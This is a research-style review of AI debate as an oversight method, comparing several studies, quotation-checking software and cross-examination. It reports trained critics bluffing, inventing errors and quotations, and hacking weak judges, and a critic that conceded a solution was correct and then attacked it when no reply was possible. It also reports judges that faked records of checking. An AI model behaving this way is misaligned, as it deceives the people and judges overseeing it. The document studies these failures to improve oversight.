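In other experiments, Kenton and colleagues told the debaters to be dishonest. They told the generator to hide a subtle error in its solution and give a wrong answer. It did so at first, once writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." As training went on, it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems correctly, reaching about the same peak accuracy as a generator with normal instructions.

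With the weakened judge, the critic was also told to do whatever it took to produce the wrong verdict. At first the critic was vague, and often missed obvious errors or conceded to flawed mathematics. Later it invented arithmetic mistakes and bluffed frequently. Training did not correct this, and the judge was still fooled, although the generator's accuracy improved.

The researchers conclude that the incentives of debate can override instructions to mislead. Their results support this for the generator, which could win more easily with a correct solution, but not for the critic. Training removed the generator's dishonesty and the critic's honesty because both made it harder to win votes.

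### What a reply restored

Some runs with the weakened judge added a third turn, in which the generator answered the critique. This further improved the judge's reliability and the generator's accuracy, which nearly matched the accuracy achieved with the standard judge and no reply. The judge's few words were again about mathematical details. In preliminary experiments with the standard judge, the extra turn brought no benefit because that judge already performed adequately without it.

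The reply did not make the critic honest. Kenton and colleagues describe the critic's behaviour as similar with and without the extra turn. The generator also learned to answer with bold type, capital letters and accusations. So the reply seems to have reduced the damage from bluffing but left the incentive to bluff in place.

Only one published transcript includes a reply, and in it the generator complains of being misrepresented. The problem gives two equations relating x and y and asks for a number based on their sum. The generator first showed that x and y must differ, then studied a function to see how they could. The critic, Bob, asked the judge to examine the second step carefully and described it as the generator's justification for why x and y could differ. The generator replied, "Bob misrepresents my argument", and pointed out that it had already shown that they differ.

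This complaint is partly fair, because the critic had blurred the order of the argument. But the generator also called the critique "baseless", even though the critic hadn't named any error and had only told the judge where to look. The judge correctly ruled for the generator. In a brief explanation, it said the critique offered "no valid challenge", but it didn't mention whether anyone had been misrepresented. If complaints like this tend to accompany winning replies, training will reward the generator for making them, whether or not they are fair.

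### Why critiques needed a word limit

In early experiments without a word limit, the critic's responses grew longer until it won almost every debate. The judge was biased towards long critiques, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced the reward in proportion to the number of words over the limit. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

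The critic has an advantage because it can read the solution before deciding how to attack, while the generator has to prepare for every possible attack. A long critique adds to this advantage by giving the judge more claims to check.

Limiting the length of critiques also has drawbacks. Kenton and colleagues warn that a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error. A limit also gives an honest critic a reason to leave out the context of a quotation, because the context takes up space. Nobody has measured whether shorter critiques contain fewer misquotations.

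Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models and rules will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. Their favourable results therefore depend on both the restrictions they chose and the presence of a critic.

### Another team, and a critic that changed its mind

Kenton and colleagues contrast their work with that of another team, which trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time. That team's generator also became more accurate, but the critics learned to defeat correct solutions with spurious objections.

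| | Kenton and colleagues | The other team |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Similar to a school mathematics contest, and still difficult for the debaters | From a set called MATH, which the debaters could already mostly solve |
| Limits on debaters | Critiques of up to 150 words, with unlimited private reasoning | Private reasoning of up to 768 tokens (several hundred words) |
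| Generator's accuracy | Rose and stayed high | Rose |
| Judge's reliability | Stable for much longer than without a critic | Fell as the judge rejected more correct solutions |

The other team's critics declared solutions incomplete or inadequate in strong, emotional language, and the judge gave in. They didn't need to misquote anyone. In a longer format, the critic spoke before and after the generator's reply. It learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, which gave the generator nothing to rebut, and then to condemn the solution in the final speech, when the generator could no longer answer. A judge could have seen this contradiction by looking back at the transcript.

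The generator could improve while the judge was getting worse, because training compares solutions with one another. A correct solution only has to lose less often than an incorrect one. Suppose the critic defeats 80% of correct solutions and 95% of incorrect ones. The generator then receives an average reward of 0.20 for a correct solution and 0.05 for an incorrect one, so it keeps learning to produce correct solutions even though the judge rejects most of them.

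Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to task difficulty. They think the other team's model had so little left to learn that the team had to weaken it by restricting its reasoning. Their own model had real room to improve at both solving problems and criticising solutions. This explanation is plausible, since a critic has more incentive to invent errors when there are few genuine ones to find.

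The judge's strength could matter as much. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, their critic also turned to bluffing and emphatic language. When the other team used a stronger judge, the same model as its debaters, the same kind of hacking developed more slowly and was less severe. The two studies also differed in their training methods and in how much the critic could write, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The other team's main results come from a single random seed, so chance may also have played a part.

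The two teams disagree more about what to emphasise than about what happened. Kenton and colleagues measure success mainly by whether the generator keeps giving correct answers, while the other team thinks the critic's dishonesty may be its most important finding. Carro and colleagues, who review both, call debate a promising way to train models but say that preventing debaters from exploiting judges "remains an open challenge".

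### An earlier experiment with checked quotations

An older experiment had more encouraging results. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debater had to defend an assigned answer. There were two rounds, and both debaters spoke at the same time in each, so they could respond to each other only in the second.

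The researchers generated two speeches at the same point in a debate, estimated how confident the judge would end up in that debater's answer after each, and trained the model to prefer the speech with the higher estimate. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had trained on human verdicts. The fully trained debater beat the starting version 82.5% of the time, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants, trained to persuade the judge without an opponent, also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

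After training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words. The consultant quoted 70% less after training, though that result was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in the trained consultant's second speech was repeated from its first. Software showed the judge whether each quotation appeared in the story, which may be why the debater learned to quote more instead of making things up. The software didn't check what the debaters said about each other.

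Verifying quotations doesn't stop a debater from misdescribing them. In a debate between two copies of the trained model about why a family was travelling, Debater A said they were missionaries hoping to colonise new planets, and quoted a character saying that "we should have a good-sized community built up". Debater B replied that this statement was not about "establishing a community". The software had verified A's quotation, but it couldn't flag that B's description contradicted it.

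Both debaters also opened their second speeches with almost the same accusation, that the other's argument was "based on a misinterpretation" of a character's words. This is only one transcript, but it suggests that the accusation may have become a formula that debaters use whether or not the opponent has misinterpreted anything.

Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that such replies affected the judge. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who never saw each other's arguments. They were just as accurate after single-round debates, which allowed no replies. If replies hardly influence the judge, a model gains little from either misrepresenting the opponent or answering the opponent well. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that debate training discourages straw men.

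Arnesen and colleagues found some evidence against judge hacking. They also showed the debates to GPT-4o, which they hadn't used for training. The debaters' win rates under GPT-4o and the training judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. Apparently the debaters had learned to persuade judges in general, while the consultants had learned what worked on the training judge. However, the correlation could also be high if both judges had the same weakness.

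### Weak judges, missing replies and rewards for attacking

Three conditions seem likely to encourage learned distortion, but researchers have tested them to different degrees.

| Condition | Did anyone test it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | Yes, by removing its reasoning and shortening its responses together | Researchers reported invented quotations, but didn't count them under either judge |
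| No chance to reply | Partly | A reply helped the weakened judge, but the critic's behaviour stayed similar |
| Reward only for attacking | Not on its own | Experiments with other rewards didn't measure distortion |

The strongest evidence that the reward is to blame is that the critic stopped following its instructions to be honest. Kenton and colleagues tried two ways of rewarding it for honesty instead, both using the true answers. One rewarded the critic for correctly classifying a fixed set of solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this well. The other rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change.

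The first version suggests that the model could often tell when a solution was right, so at least some of the critic's false attacks may not have been honest mistakes. The second suggests that persuading this judge of the truth is harder to learn than attacking everything. The researchers didn't examine the critics' arguments in either version, so nobody knows whether these critics misquoted less. Developers also couldn't use these rewards on the tasks debate is meant for, where they don't know the answers.

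Other changes that don't require an answer key could also reduce the pressure to attack. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws and, separately, leaving the critic untrained. In these preliminary experiments, the generator did no better than it did without a critic. They conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the generator. But they also cite an experiment that selected the best of several outputs instead of training on them. In that experiment, adding a critic made the generator's answers more accurate, and optimising the critic added little. If that result holds up in training, developers could get much of the benefit of debate without rewarding a critic for winning.

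Researchers could help settle which condition matters most by training critics with each judge and each reward, then counting the quotations the critics invent. The solutions and critiques are all text, so researchers could find invented quotations by searching each solution for the words the critic attributes to it.

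## Checking quotations

Debate researchers have used software since at least 2023 to check whether quoted words appear in a text. The text has mostly been the story or article that the judge can't read. The same software could also search a debater's speeches for words that the opponent attributes to them.

### How the software checks a quotation

Khan and colleagues describe the procedure in most detail. A debater puts tags around the words it is quoting from the story. The software removes punctuation from the quotation and the story, changes both to lower case, and searches the story for an exact match. If it finds one, it marks the quotation as verified, and otherwise as unverified. It does not check untagged words, even if they are in quotation marks.

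Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow. Khan and colleagues explained the marks to model judges and told them not to trust unverified quotations, or anything in plain quotation marks. They also warned debaters that unverified quotations would count against them.

Michael and colleagues had earlier used yellow for the opposite purpose, to highlight the "certified" quotations, which could take up a third of each speech. A panel beside the transcript listed the quotations in the order they appear in the story. If one debater quoted a passage and the other quoted the next words, the judge would see the two together.

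In their 2024 experiments with weak judges, Kenton and colleagues used almost the same check as Khan and colleagues, but asked debaters for "passages" instead of "quotes". Models asked for quotes tended to quote only what characters in a story said, and found nothing to quote in articles that had no characters. Only three of the nine tasks came with an article to search. On the five text-only tasks without one, the debaters' instructions didn't mention quotation.

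In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) gave debaters reference sources about COVID-19 and had them cite these as evidence. Human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% after them. But the experiment compared debate with consultancy and did not test whether checking citations affects accuracy. A citation only identifies the claimed source, while a verified quotation also establishes that the quoted words appear in it.

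*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) uses verified quotations in debates about whether a model's response contains errors. Debaters use tags to quote the task's requirements. The instructions also ask them to state the opponent's strongest correct point, but the tags aren't meant for quoting the opponent. Kenton and colleagues didn't penalise misquotation in the 2026 training experiments, where the critic learned to invent quotations.

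### What verified quotations did for accuracy

Khan and colleagues used copies of GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, as debaters. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Help the judge received | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Consultants could use verified quotations too, so the table doesn't show how much the quotations contributed. To find out, Khan and colleagues also ran some debates with only arguments and others with only quotations. The model judge was less accurate with arguments alone, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was more accurate with quotations alone than with both. So free argument, including whatever the debaters said about each other, helped the dishonest side on balance.

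Kenton and colleagues (2024) take this as a sign that the judge's accuracy comes more from the quotation check than from the arguments. They doubt that people supervising much more capable AI would have such a tool. That concern is fair for source texts, since a new scientific question may have no trusted document to search, but it doesn't apply to the opponent's words, because every debate leaves a transcript.

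### An accurate quotation of the opponent fails

Under Khan and colleagues' rules, a debater who quotes the opponent exactly is worse off than one who quotes the story. Suppose debater B puts tags around debater A's words. The software searches the story, doesn't find them, and marks them as unverified. If B uses plain quotation marks instead, the judge has instructions to distrust those too. B's quotation can pass the check only if A took the words from the story.

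An exact quotation of A therefore gets the same mark as an invented one, so B has no reason to quote A exactly rather than paraphrase. This is an odd side effect of a system meant to encourage accurate quotation. It would be easy to fix by giving quotations from the transcript their own tag and checking them against the transcript.

An older method already covered quotations from the debate itself. In *Writeup*, Barnes and colleagues describe "simple references", which let a debater put braces around a piece of text and number it, as in {some text}=(3). The debater can then write "(3)" in place of the text, or (3)="some text" to show it again, and the judge can trust that the words are reproduced correctly.

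The purpose was to save space, since an argument and its supporting claims could take up only 250 characters. A's sentence in the drug debate, "The drug lowered blood pressure in patients over 60; in younger patients the trial found no effect", is about 100 characters long, so repeating it would use 40% of the limit. Citing it as "(3)" takes three characters. A debater who can point to the opponent's exact words this briefly has less excuse for a loose paraphrase.

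However, a reference can still mislead if B chooses which text goes inside the braces. B could put them around only "the trial found no effect", and the judge would see an exact copy of a misleading fragment. A reference to A's whole statement would prevent this.

Copying a phrase exactly also doesn't settle what it means. OpenAI's debaters argued about a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside it. One debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and air together when defending one step of the argument, and only the ice when defending another. A reference would have reproduced the phrase correctly every time without showing that its meaning had changed.

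None of the later experiments described here extends its quotation check to the transcript.

### The drug debate under a transcript check

Suppose developers run Khan and colleagues' software on A's speeches instead of a story. The software removes punctuation and capital letters, so A's sentence becomes "the drug lowered blood pressure in patients over 60 in younger patients the trial found no effect". B then tries several ways of reporting it.

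| What B writes | Result | Is it fair to A? |
|---|---|---|
| A said, "The drug failed in older patients." | Unverified | No, A never said it |
| A said, "The drug lowers blood pressure in patients over 60." | Unverified | Yes, B only changed the tense |
| A said, "The trial found no effect." | Verified | No, it leaves out "in younger patients" |
| A said, "In patients over 60, in younger patients, the trial found no effect." | Verified | No, the new punctuation reverses A's claim about older patients |
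| A has conceded that the drug is useless. | Not tested | No |

The software accepts the altered punctuation because it ignores the semicolon that separated A's two findings. A plain character search would also find "effective in older patients" inside "ineffective in older patients". If it deletes full stops, it would treat "1.5" and "15" as the same number. Developers can fix these faults by matching whole words, keeping decimal points and comparing punctuation separately.

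An exact-match check doesn't catch the clipped quotation, because B copied every word correctly. The check is also harder on a debater who shortens a quotation openly than on one who does so silently. If B marks an omission in the middle with an ellipsis, the quotation fails because the remaining words no longer form an unbroken string in the source, but it passes if B silently cuts the beginning.

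Software, rather than the debater, may have clipped a quotation. Khan and colleagues' software sometimes shortened speeches that ran over the word limit, and added a note saying so. When the cut fell inside a quotation, the software closed the quotation there so that it could still check what remained.

A pass-or-fail check also treats a small misquotation the same as an invented quotation. Khan and colleagues counted a quotation as fake only if it was longer than seven words and shared no sequences of words with the story. Developers could report near matches by showing the judge which words differ. The altered question in the debate about two doctors would then have appeared as a near match, and the judge could have decided whether the change mattered.

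### How debaters might adapt

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, debaters generated up to 32 versions of each speech and a model chose the most persuasive. The software checked the quotations before this choice, so the model could see which were genuine. Debaters whose speeches were chosen this way used more verified quotations than those that wrote only one version. Weaker debaters were more likely to invent quotations.

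A transcript check might have a similar effect on what debaters say about each other. Invented quotations are the easiest to catch, so a debater trained against the check would probably stop using them first. It might then quote fairly, or turn to clipped quotations and paraphrases, which the check doesn't penalize. The number of failed quotations would fall in either case, and developers could mistake the drop for greater honesty.

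The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 would be a good subject for this test. Researchers could subtract some reward for each quotation that doesn't appear in the solution, then read a sample of critiques to see whether the critic had become fairer or had switched to misleading paraphrases.

### Credit that a quotation hasn't earned

A "verified" mark shows that the quoted words appear in the source, but a judge may take it to mean that the debater's point is sound. The mark could therefore make a clipped quotation more convincing than if it had not been checked.

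Khan and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this. With their early instructions, the model judge gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones. In debates on 150 questions, they kept the quoted words but either removed the verification tags or relabelled one side's verified quotations as unverified. The judge's accuracy stayed about the same.

They then rewrote the instructions to stress the difference. Accuracy was then high when the dishonest debater's quotations carried the unverified mark, and low when the honest debater's did. Since the quotations were the same, the marks must have changed the verdicts. Marks should have this effect when they expose invented quotations. But a clipped quotation carries the same mark as a fair one, so a judge who follows these instructions would probably give it the same credit. The researchers didn't test misleading quotations separately,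 so the size of this effect is unknown.

The instructions also left the judge poorly prepared for clipping. The judge had to consider whether it could trust the arguments "based on verified quotes", but its instructions didn't include even one sentence warning that a verified quotation can mislead. Under the debaters' instructions, by contrast, they would earn points for exposing misleading quotations.

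People may give quotations similar weight. Of 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding. In consultancies, dishonest experts often chose genuine quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer and left out those that would have refuted it. Judges found it hard to tell whether evidence was missing because it didn't exist or because the expert was hiding it. That problem contributed to 74% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies.

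In a debate, the other debater can supply the missing quotation, but doesn't always. The percentages Khan and colleagues report fit a total of 57 wrong verdicts after debates. In 38 of these, the honest debater had chosen quotations poorly, for example by overlooking a passage that would have disproved the opponent's claim. In 15, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and a judge who mostly counts verified quotations would be unfair to a debater defending such an answer. The researchers didn't attribute any of the 57 to unverified quotations from the honest debater.

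A verified quotation can prove very little. In a debate published by Arnesen and colleagues about why a family was travelling, one debater argued that the motive was money. The debater quoted the grandfather's complaint about "these '23 models", which "never were any good", and said the family's disappointment with their vehicle supported a financial motive. The software correctly verified the quotation, although it was close to irrelevant to why the family was travelling.

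Developers need not drop the marks, since quotations made the judge more accurate overall in Khan and colleagues' experiments. But a narrower label, such as "exact words found", might discourage judges from reading too much into a match. Some judges will misuse any label, though. The model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations even when instructed not to trust them.

### Showing where the words came from

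Developers could add several kinds of information to a transcript check. The reading costs below are rough, and no experiment has compared these options.

| Addition | What it catches | What it misses | Extra reading for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and turn | Words from the wrong speaker, or from a position the opponent has since changed | Clipping, and views the speaker was only reporting | A few words per quotation |
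| Surrounding sentences | Most clipping | Context further away, and all paraphrases | Perhaps 10 to 50 words per quotation |
| A button that expands the quotation | Any clipping the judge thinks to look for | Clipping the judge doesn't suspect | None until the judge uses it |
| A model's opinion of a paraphrase | Some false paraphrases | Distortions the model doesn't recognise, and weak men | A label, or a sentence of explanation |

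Recording the speaker matters because a search of the whole transcript can match the wrong person's words. B could write "The drug failed in older patients" in round one, then attribute those words to A in round two. The software would find them in B's own speech and verify the quotation. It should therefore search only earlier speeches by the debater to whom the quotation is attributed.

Even a correctly labelled quotation can mislead if the speaker was describing someone else's view. Suppose A writes, "B's case depends on showing that the drug failed in older patients." B then quotes A as saying that "the drug failed in older patients". The speaker, turn and wording are correct, but A was only describing what B had to show. The press aide who quoted Al Gore on smoking did the same thing.

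Showing the complete sentence would expose this trick and restore "in younger patients" to the clipped quotation about the trial. Suppose a debate follows Khan and colleagues' format, and each debater quotes the other twice in each of the last two rounds, for a total of eight quotations. If every quotation is five words long and comes from a sentence as long as A's, showing the full sentences adds about 100 words to a transcript of 900. Showing another sentence on each side brings the added text to about 370 words, which is a lot for a hurried judge to read.

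B can also get around a fixed amount of context by choosing a quotation that depends on text outside it. If A defines "older patients" in one paragraph and calls them "this group" in the next, B can quote the later sentence so that the definition isn't displayed. Even when the judge sees the relevant context, the judge may give it too little weight, as happened in the debate about Perat.

Extra context is harder to provide for quotations from a source text, because researchers limit how much of the text the judge sees. Adding 250 characters on each side of a 250-character quotation would triple the amount revealed, which might make judges more accurate just because they see more of the story. To isolate the benefit of context, an experiment would have to show the same amount of text to judges who get context and judges who don't.

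Letting the judge expand a quotation avoids unnecessary reading, but it only helps if the judge uses the option, and weak model judges may not. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gpt-oss-20B checked programs less often once a critic had spoken, and checked them in only 16% of the reviewed debates that were limited to opening speeches. Expanding a quotation takes much less effort than checking a program, so the judge might do it more often. Developers could also expand a few quotations at random, so that debaters couldn't count on the judge leaving them unexpanded.

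### Asking a model whether a paraphrase is fair

A search for matching words can't test a paraphrase, so developers would need a model to compare it with the original. They could give the model both A's speech and B's description of it, then ask whether A is committed to what B attributes to A. This is a narrower question than who wins the debate.

None of the debate experiments described here measured how accurately a model can detect distorted paraphrases. Developers would need to know what share of distortions it catches and what share of fair paraphrases it wrongly flags. Suppose it catches 80% of distortions and flags 10% of fair paraphrases, and one paraphrase in ten is distorted. Out of 100 paraphrases, it would correctly flag eight and wrongly flag nine, so more than half of its warnings would be false.

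Such a checker could still discourage distortion. If the judge in the payoff model accepts every warning and notices nothing else, B wins 37% of the time with faithful replies and 20% with distorted ones. But every false warning gives A an advantage it may not have earned. The judge should therefore treat a warning as a reason to reread A's words, not as proof that B distorted them.

The average detection rate can also hide a weakness that debaters learn to exploit. If the same checker catches only 30% of distortions involving statistical language, B wins 45% of the time by using them. A weak model might well accept "the drug does nothing for younger patients" as a paraphrase of "the difference did not reach statistical significance". A stronger model would be more likely to distinguish the two. However, if developers use another copy of the debater as the checker, it may accept the same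 paraphrases the debater did.

The checker might also pretend to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that when weaker judges did try to verify something, they were more likely to produce a rationalisation or a made-up record of checking. One safeguard would be to have the checker quote the words in A's speech that support or contradict the paraphrase. Software could then search the speech for those words. This would catch invented quotations, although the checker could still quote an irrelevant sentence.

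Even a very accurate checker would pass a weak man, because A did make the argument that B attacks. To catch it, the checker would have to identify A's main argument and determine whether B answered it, which is closer to judging the whole debate. The checker would also have to detect when B describes A's position without naming A, since a debater could evade paraphrase checks by writing "some would argue" instead of "A argues".

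Developers could run many of these checks before the judge reads anything. Khan and colleagues' software already gave priority to speeches within the word limits, and it could also return a speech with an invented quotation for the debater to rewrite. The judge would have nothing extra to read, but would also never find out that the debater had invented a quotation. Developers could still penalise the rejected speech in training, since otherwise the debater would lose nothing by trying an invented quotation first.

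## Replies, cross-examination and agreed restatements

A quotation check can't detect an unfair paraphrase, but the misrepresented debater usually can. To correct the record, that debater needs a turn, enough words to explain, and a judge who believes the explanation.

### What a correction costs

Suppose debater B tells the judge, "A has conceded that the drug is useless." Debater A can answer, "B says I conceded that the drug is useless. I wrote that it 'lowered blood pressure in patients over 60'." B's claim takes eight words and A's correction takes 20, which would be 40% of the reply under the tightest limit that Kenton and colleagues tried for critiques and rebuttals. If B reports "did not reach statistical significance" as "does nothing", A has to quote the original and explain the difference, and a lay judge has to trust A about the statistics.

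Answering a distortion also lets B choose the subject. In *Writeup*, Barnes and colleagues report that dishonest debaters in OpenAI's early free-text debates often steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their own arguments. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections a debater had answered. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent their turns attacking the other side's case instead of building their own. A debater who corrects every distortion could do worse for the same reason.

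The judge can do some of this work by asking B where A said it. In regular feedback sessions held by Michael and colleagues, debaters and judges found that asking a debater to expand a quotation could help. Asking a dishonest expert for evidence against their own answer was less useful, because the expert could say that the story contained none. B would have more trouble lying about A's speech, since the judge can read it.

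Giving debaters a turn to reply doesn't reliably improve accuracy. It helped the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' training runs, but made no measurable difference in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. When the research group Arcadia Alignment tested debate by selecting the best of several outputs, adding a rebuttal made the chosen solutions more accurate on programming problems and abstract puzzles, but less accurate on proofs in the formal language Lean. These results cover replies of every kind, so they don't show how well replies correct misquotations.

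### Who gets the last word

In a sequential debate, debater B reads debater A's speech before replying. Kenton and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that this may favour B, who can rebut A's final speech while A can't rebut B's. In a simultaneous debate, both write at once, so neither can answer the other's final speech.

In a three-round debate, one of the six speeches goes unanswered if the debaters take turns, and two do if they speak simultaneously. The simultaneous format is fairer to the debaters but gives them more chances to misrepresent each other without a reply. If both do so, the effects on the verdict might cancel out, but the judge would finish with a worse account of both cases.

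Turn order also determines who can answer a complaint. Suppose that in the final round of a simultaneous debate, A complains that B distorted A's words in round two. B is writing a final speech at the same time and can't see the complaint. That works well if the complaint is true, but if it is false, B has no chance to defend the paraphrase. In a sequential debate where B speaks after A, B could dispute the complaint whether or not it was true.

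Adding another speech only changes who speaks last. Developers could instead end the debate with a turn where each debater may only cite complete sentences from the transcript, perhaps using the numbered references that Barnes and colleagues devised. Debater A could then place its original sentence beside Debater B's version without making new claims. This would expose an invented concession, but it wouldn't help a lay judge understand statistical significance.

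It is unclear how much judges favour the last speaker. *Debatrix* (2024) had GPT-4, now an old model, judge competitive debates between four teams. GPT-4 always chose one of the two teams that spoke later, usually the last one. The researchers guess that a speaker whom nobody refutes seems more convincing, but the model may have given more weight to text near the end.

Human judges of Liu and colleagues' detective debates tended to favour the first speaker. But the two sides always spoke in the same order within a story, so the first speakers may have had the more convincing suspects.

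### Saving the best attack for the end

One of the critics described earlier learned to call a solution correct and then condemn it in the final speech, when the generator could no longer answer. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 post by a former competitive debater, compares this case with American policy debate, a school and college contest that has rules against the tactic.

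A policy debate has two teams of two speakers. At school level, each speaker gives an eight-minute "constructive" speech, which sets out arguments, and later a five-minute rebuttal. After each constructive speech, an opponent questions the speaker for three minutes. Speakers may not introduce new arguments in their rebuttals, and judges are supposed to ignore any they do introduce.

The order of the teams also changes halfway through. The affirmative team, which has to prove the proposition, gives both the first speech and the last. In exchange, the negative team gives two speeches in a row in the middle. These total 13 minutes, and the next affirmative speaker has five minutes to answer them.

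A ban on new arguments in final speeches would stop a critic from saving an objection until the end, but not from misreporting an old argument. B could present "A has conceded that the drug is useless" as a summary of the debate. To prevent this, developers could require final speeches to describe the opponent's case only in exact quotations, or in paraphrases that the opponent has already had a chance to answer. The judge would have to enforce the rule on paraphrases, and a judge who misses distortions might also miss violations of that rule.

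Elasky suggests two other remedies in the comments on the post. The first lets debaters make an argument only in their first speech or in direct response to something new. The second, from the OpenAI team's work, lets either debater give up a small part of its reward in exchange for another round.

The payoff model gives a rough idea of how large that penalty could be. B wins about 53% of debates by distorting A's words in the last speech, but only about 31% if A can reply. The reply is therefore worth about 21 percentage points to A, who would gladly give up the equivalent of five to get it. A false complaint gains only three points on average, so a five-point penalty would discourage it, provided the judge rarely accepts false complaints.

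Several commenters thought competitive debate was more useful as a warning about how rules fail. Policy debaters speak at around 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments, and debaters in other formats pick up buzzwords that judges reward. Elasky also points out that setting out a whole case at the start conflicts with the theory behind AI debate. People can do this because their cases are short, but AI debate is meant to handle arguments too large to write out in full, by exploring only the parts in dispute.

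### When a claim has two meanings

In the cases so far, the judge could tell who was misrepresenting whom by carefully rereading the original sentence. OpenAI's 2019 debates exposed a harder problem, where the original sentence supports both debaters' accounts of it.

In the physics puzzle about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. A floating object displaces its own weight in water.

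A made-up example shows what is wrong with the argument. Suppose the iceberg is 917 kg of ice, with a volume of 1,000 litres, around a 200-litre air bubble that lies entirely below the waterline. The air weighs almost nothing, so the iceberg displaces 917 litres of water both before and after the air escapes.

| Volume below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After water fills the hole |
|---|---|---|
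| Ice | 717 litres | 917 litres |
| Air | 200 litres | 0 litres |
| Total | 917 litres | 917 litres |

"The iceberg's displacement increases" is true if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but false if it means the ice and air together. The water rises only if the total displacement increases, so neither meaning makes the whole argument work, and the dishonest debater switches between them. If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the dishonest debater replies that "the iceberg" meant only the ice. If the honest debater denies that an increase in the ice's displacement would make the water spill over, the dishonest debater goes back to the total.

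Each time, the dishonest debater can complain of a straw man: "I never said the total increased. I was talking about the ice." A debater who really had been misrepresented would say the same thing. The judge can't tell the two debaters apart by rereading the claim, because it fits both meanings. The judge would have to notice, in a subject they don't know well, that the debater used one meaning to defend the first step and another to defend the second.

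The honest debater can try to point this out, but Barnes and colleagues' example of such an explanation takes up about 220 of the 250 characters allowed, and they found that these explanations didn't work reliably. The judge can't penalise every ambiguous claim either, because honest debaters also have to be brief and will inevitably make some.

Asking the dishonest debater to clarify may not help, because by then the debater knows which step is under attack and can choose whichever meaning is convenient or avoid the question. In one of the early debates, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The opponent pretended not to understand and asked a different question back.

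### Asking an earlier copy what it meant

Barnes and colleagues' solution was cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made the claim. In the iceberg debate, it works like this:

1. The dishonest debater makes the argument, and the system saves a copy of that debater.
2. The honest debater asks the copy a question of up to 200 characters, such as whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and air or only the ice.
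3. The copy answers in up to 200 characters. It has seen nothing that came later, so it doesn't know which step the honest debater plans to attack.
4. The honest debater chooses the attack. If the copy meant only the ice, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the total could stay the same. If it meant the ice and air, the claim that displacement increases is false.
5. The honest debater can show the question and answer to the judge in place of an argument.

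The judge then reads one short exchange instead of having to work out from several speeches what the debater meant. The judge spends no time on questions that nobody shows them.

Another of their examples concerns a false count of the prime numbers up to 20. The dishonest debater says there are two primes "between 5 and 10", which is true only if 5 counts. Under cross-examination, the debater says "between" means greater than 5, which leaves only 7. Including 5 would have made the claim true, but the honest debater could then have objected that the dishonest debater's ranges were inconsistent.

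Cross-examination could also protect A from a straw man. B might ask a copy of A from round one whether the drug does nothing for younger patients, and the copy might answer that the trial only failed to detect an effect. If B then claimed that A thinks the drug does nothing for them, the answer would prove B wrong. Under the 2020 rules, though, the debater who asks the question decides whether to show the answer, and B would hide this one. Developers could let either debater quote any exchange, and could also let A question its own earlier copy. If a copy from before B's attack gave the same clarification, the judge would have good evidence that A hadn't invented it afterwards.

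### Limits of cross-examination

The copy may refuse to give a clear answer. Barnes and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question, then showing the judge the evasive answer if the debater later relies on the claim. But some questions need a qualified answer. If B asks, "Does the drug work, yes or no?", A's copy might reasonably say that it depends on the patient's age, and B could then present that answer to the judge as evasive.

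The rules also let a debater ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show. This is a good way to catch a debater who keeps changing its meaning. If a copy gives each of two contradictory answers half the time, ten attempts have a 99.8% chance of producing both. But the questioner can also use repetition to find an answer that an honest debater worded badly. If an honest debater's copy words its answer badly 5% of the time, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one badly worded answer.

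Such a slip could decide the debate, because under the rules the judge must assume that at least one debater never lies and that a debater caught lying should lose. Developers could reduce the danger by showing the judge how often the copies gave each answer. A count such as "Nine out of ten copies said the claim covered only patients over 60" is harder to misuse than one selected reply.

Cross-examination also assumes that the debater had a particular meaning in mind. A reader of *Writeup* described a guessing game in which a player secretly changes the word whenever the questioner gets close. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) tests language models with a similar game, in which one model secretly picks a target from ten numbers or named things and another tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. If a debater doesn't settle on a meaning when it makes a claim,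 its copies may disagree even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Saving the debater's private reasoning with its speech might make the copies' answers more consistent.

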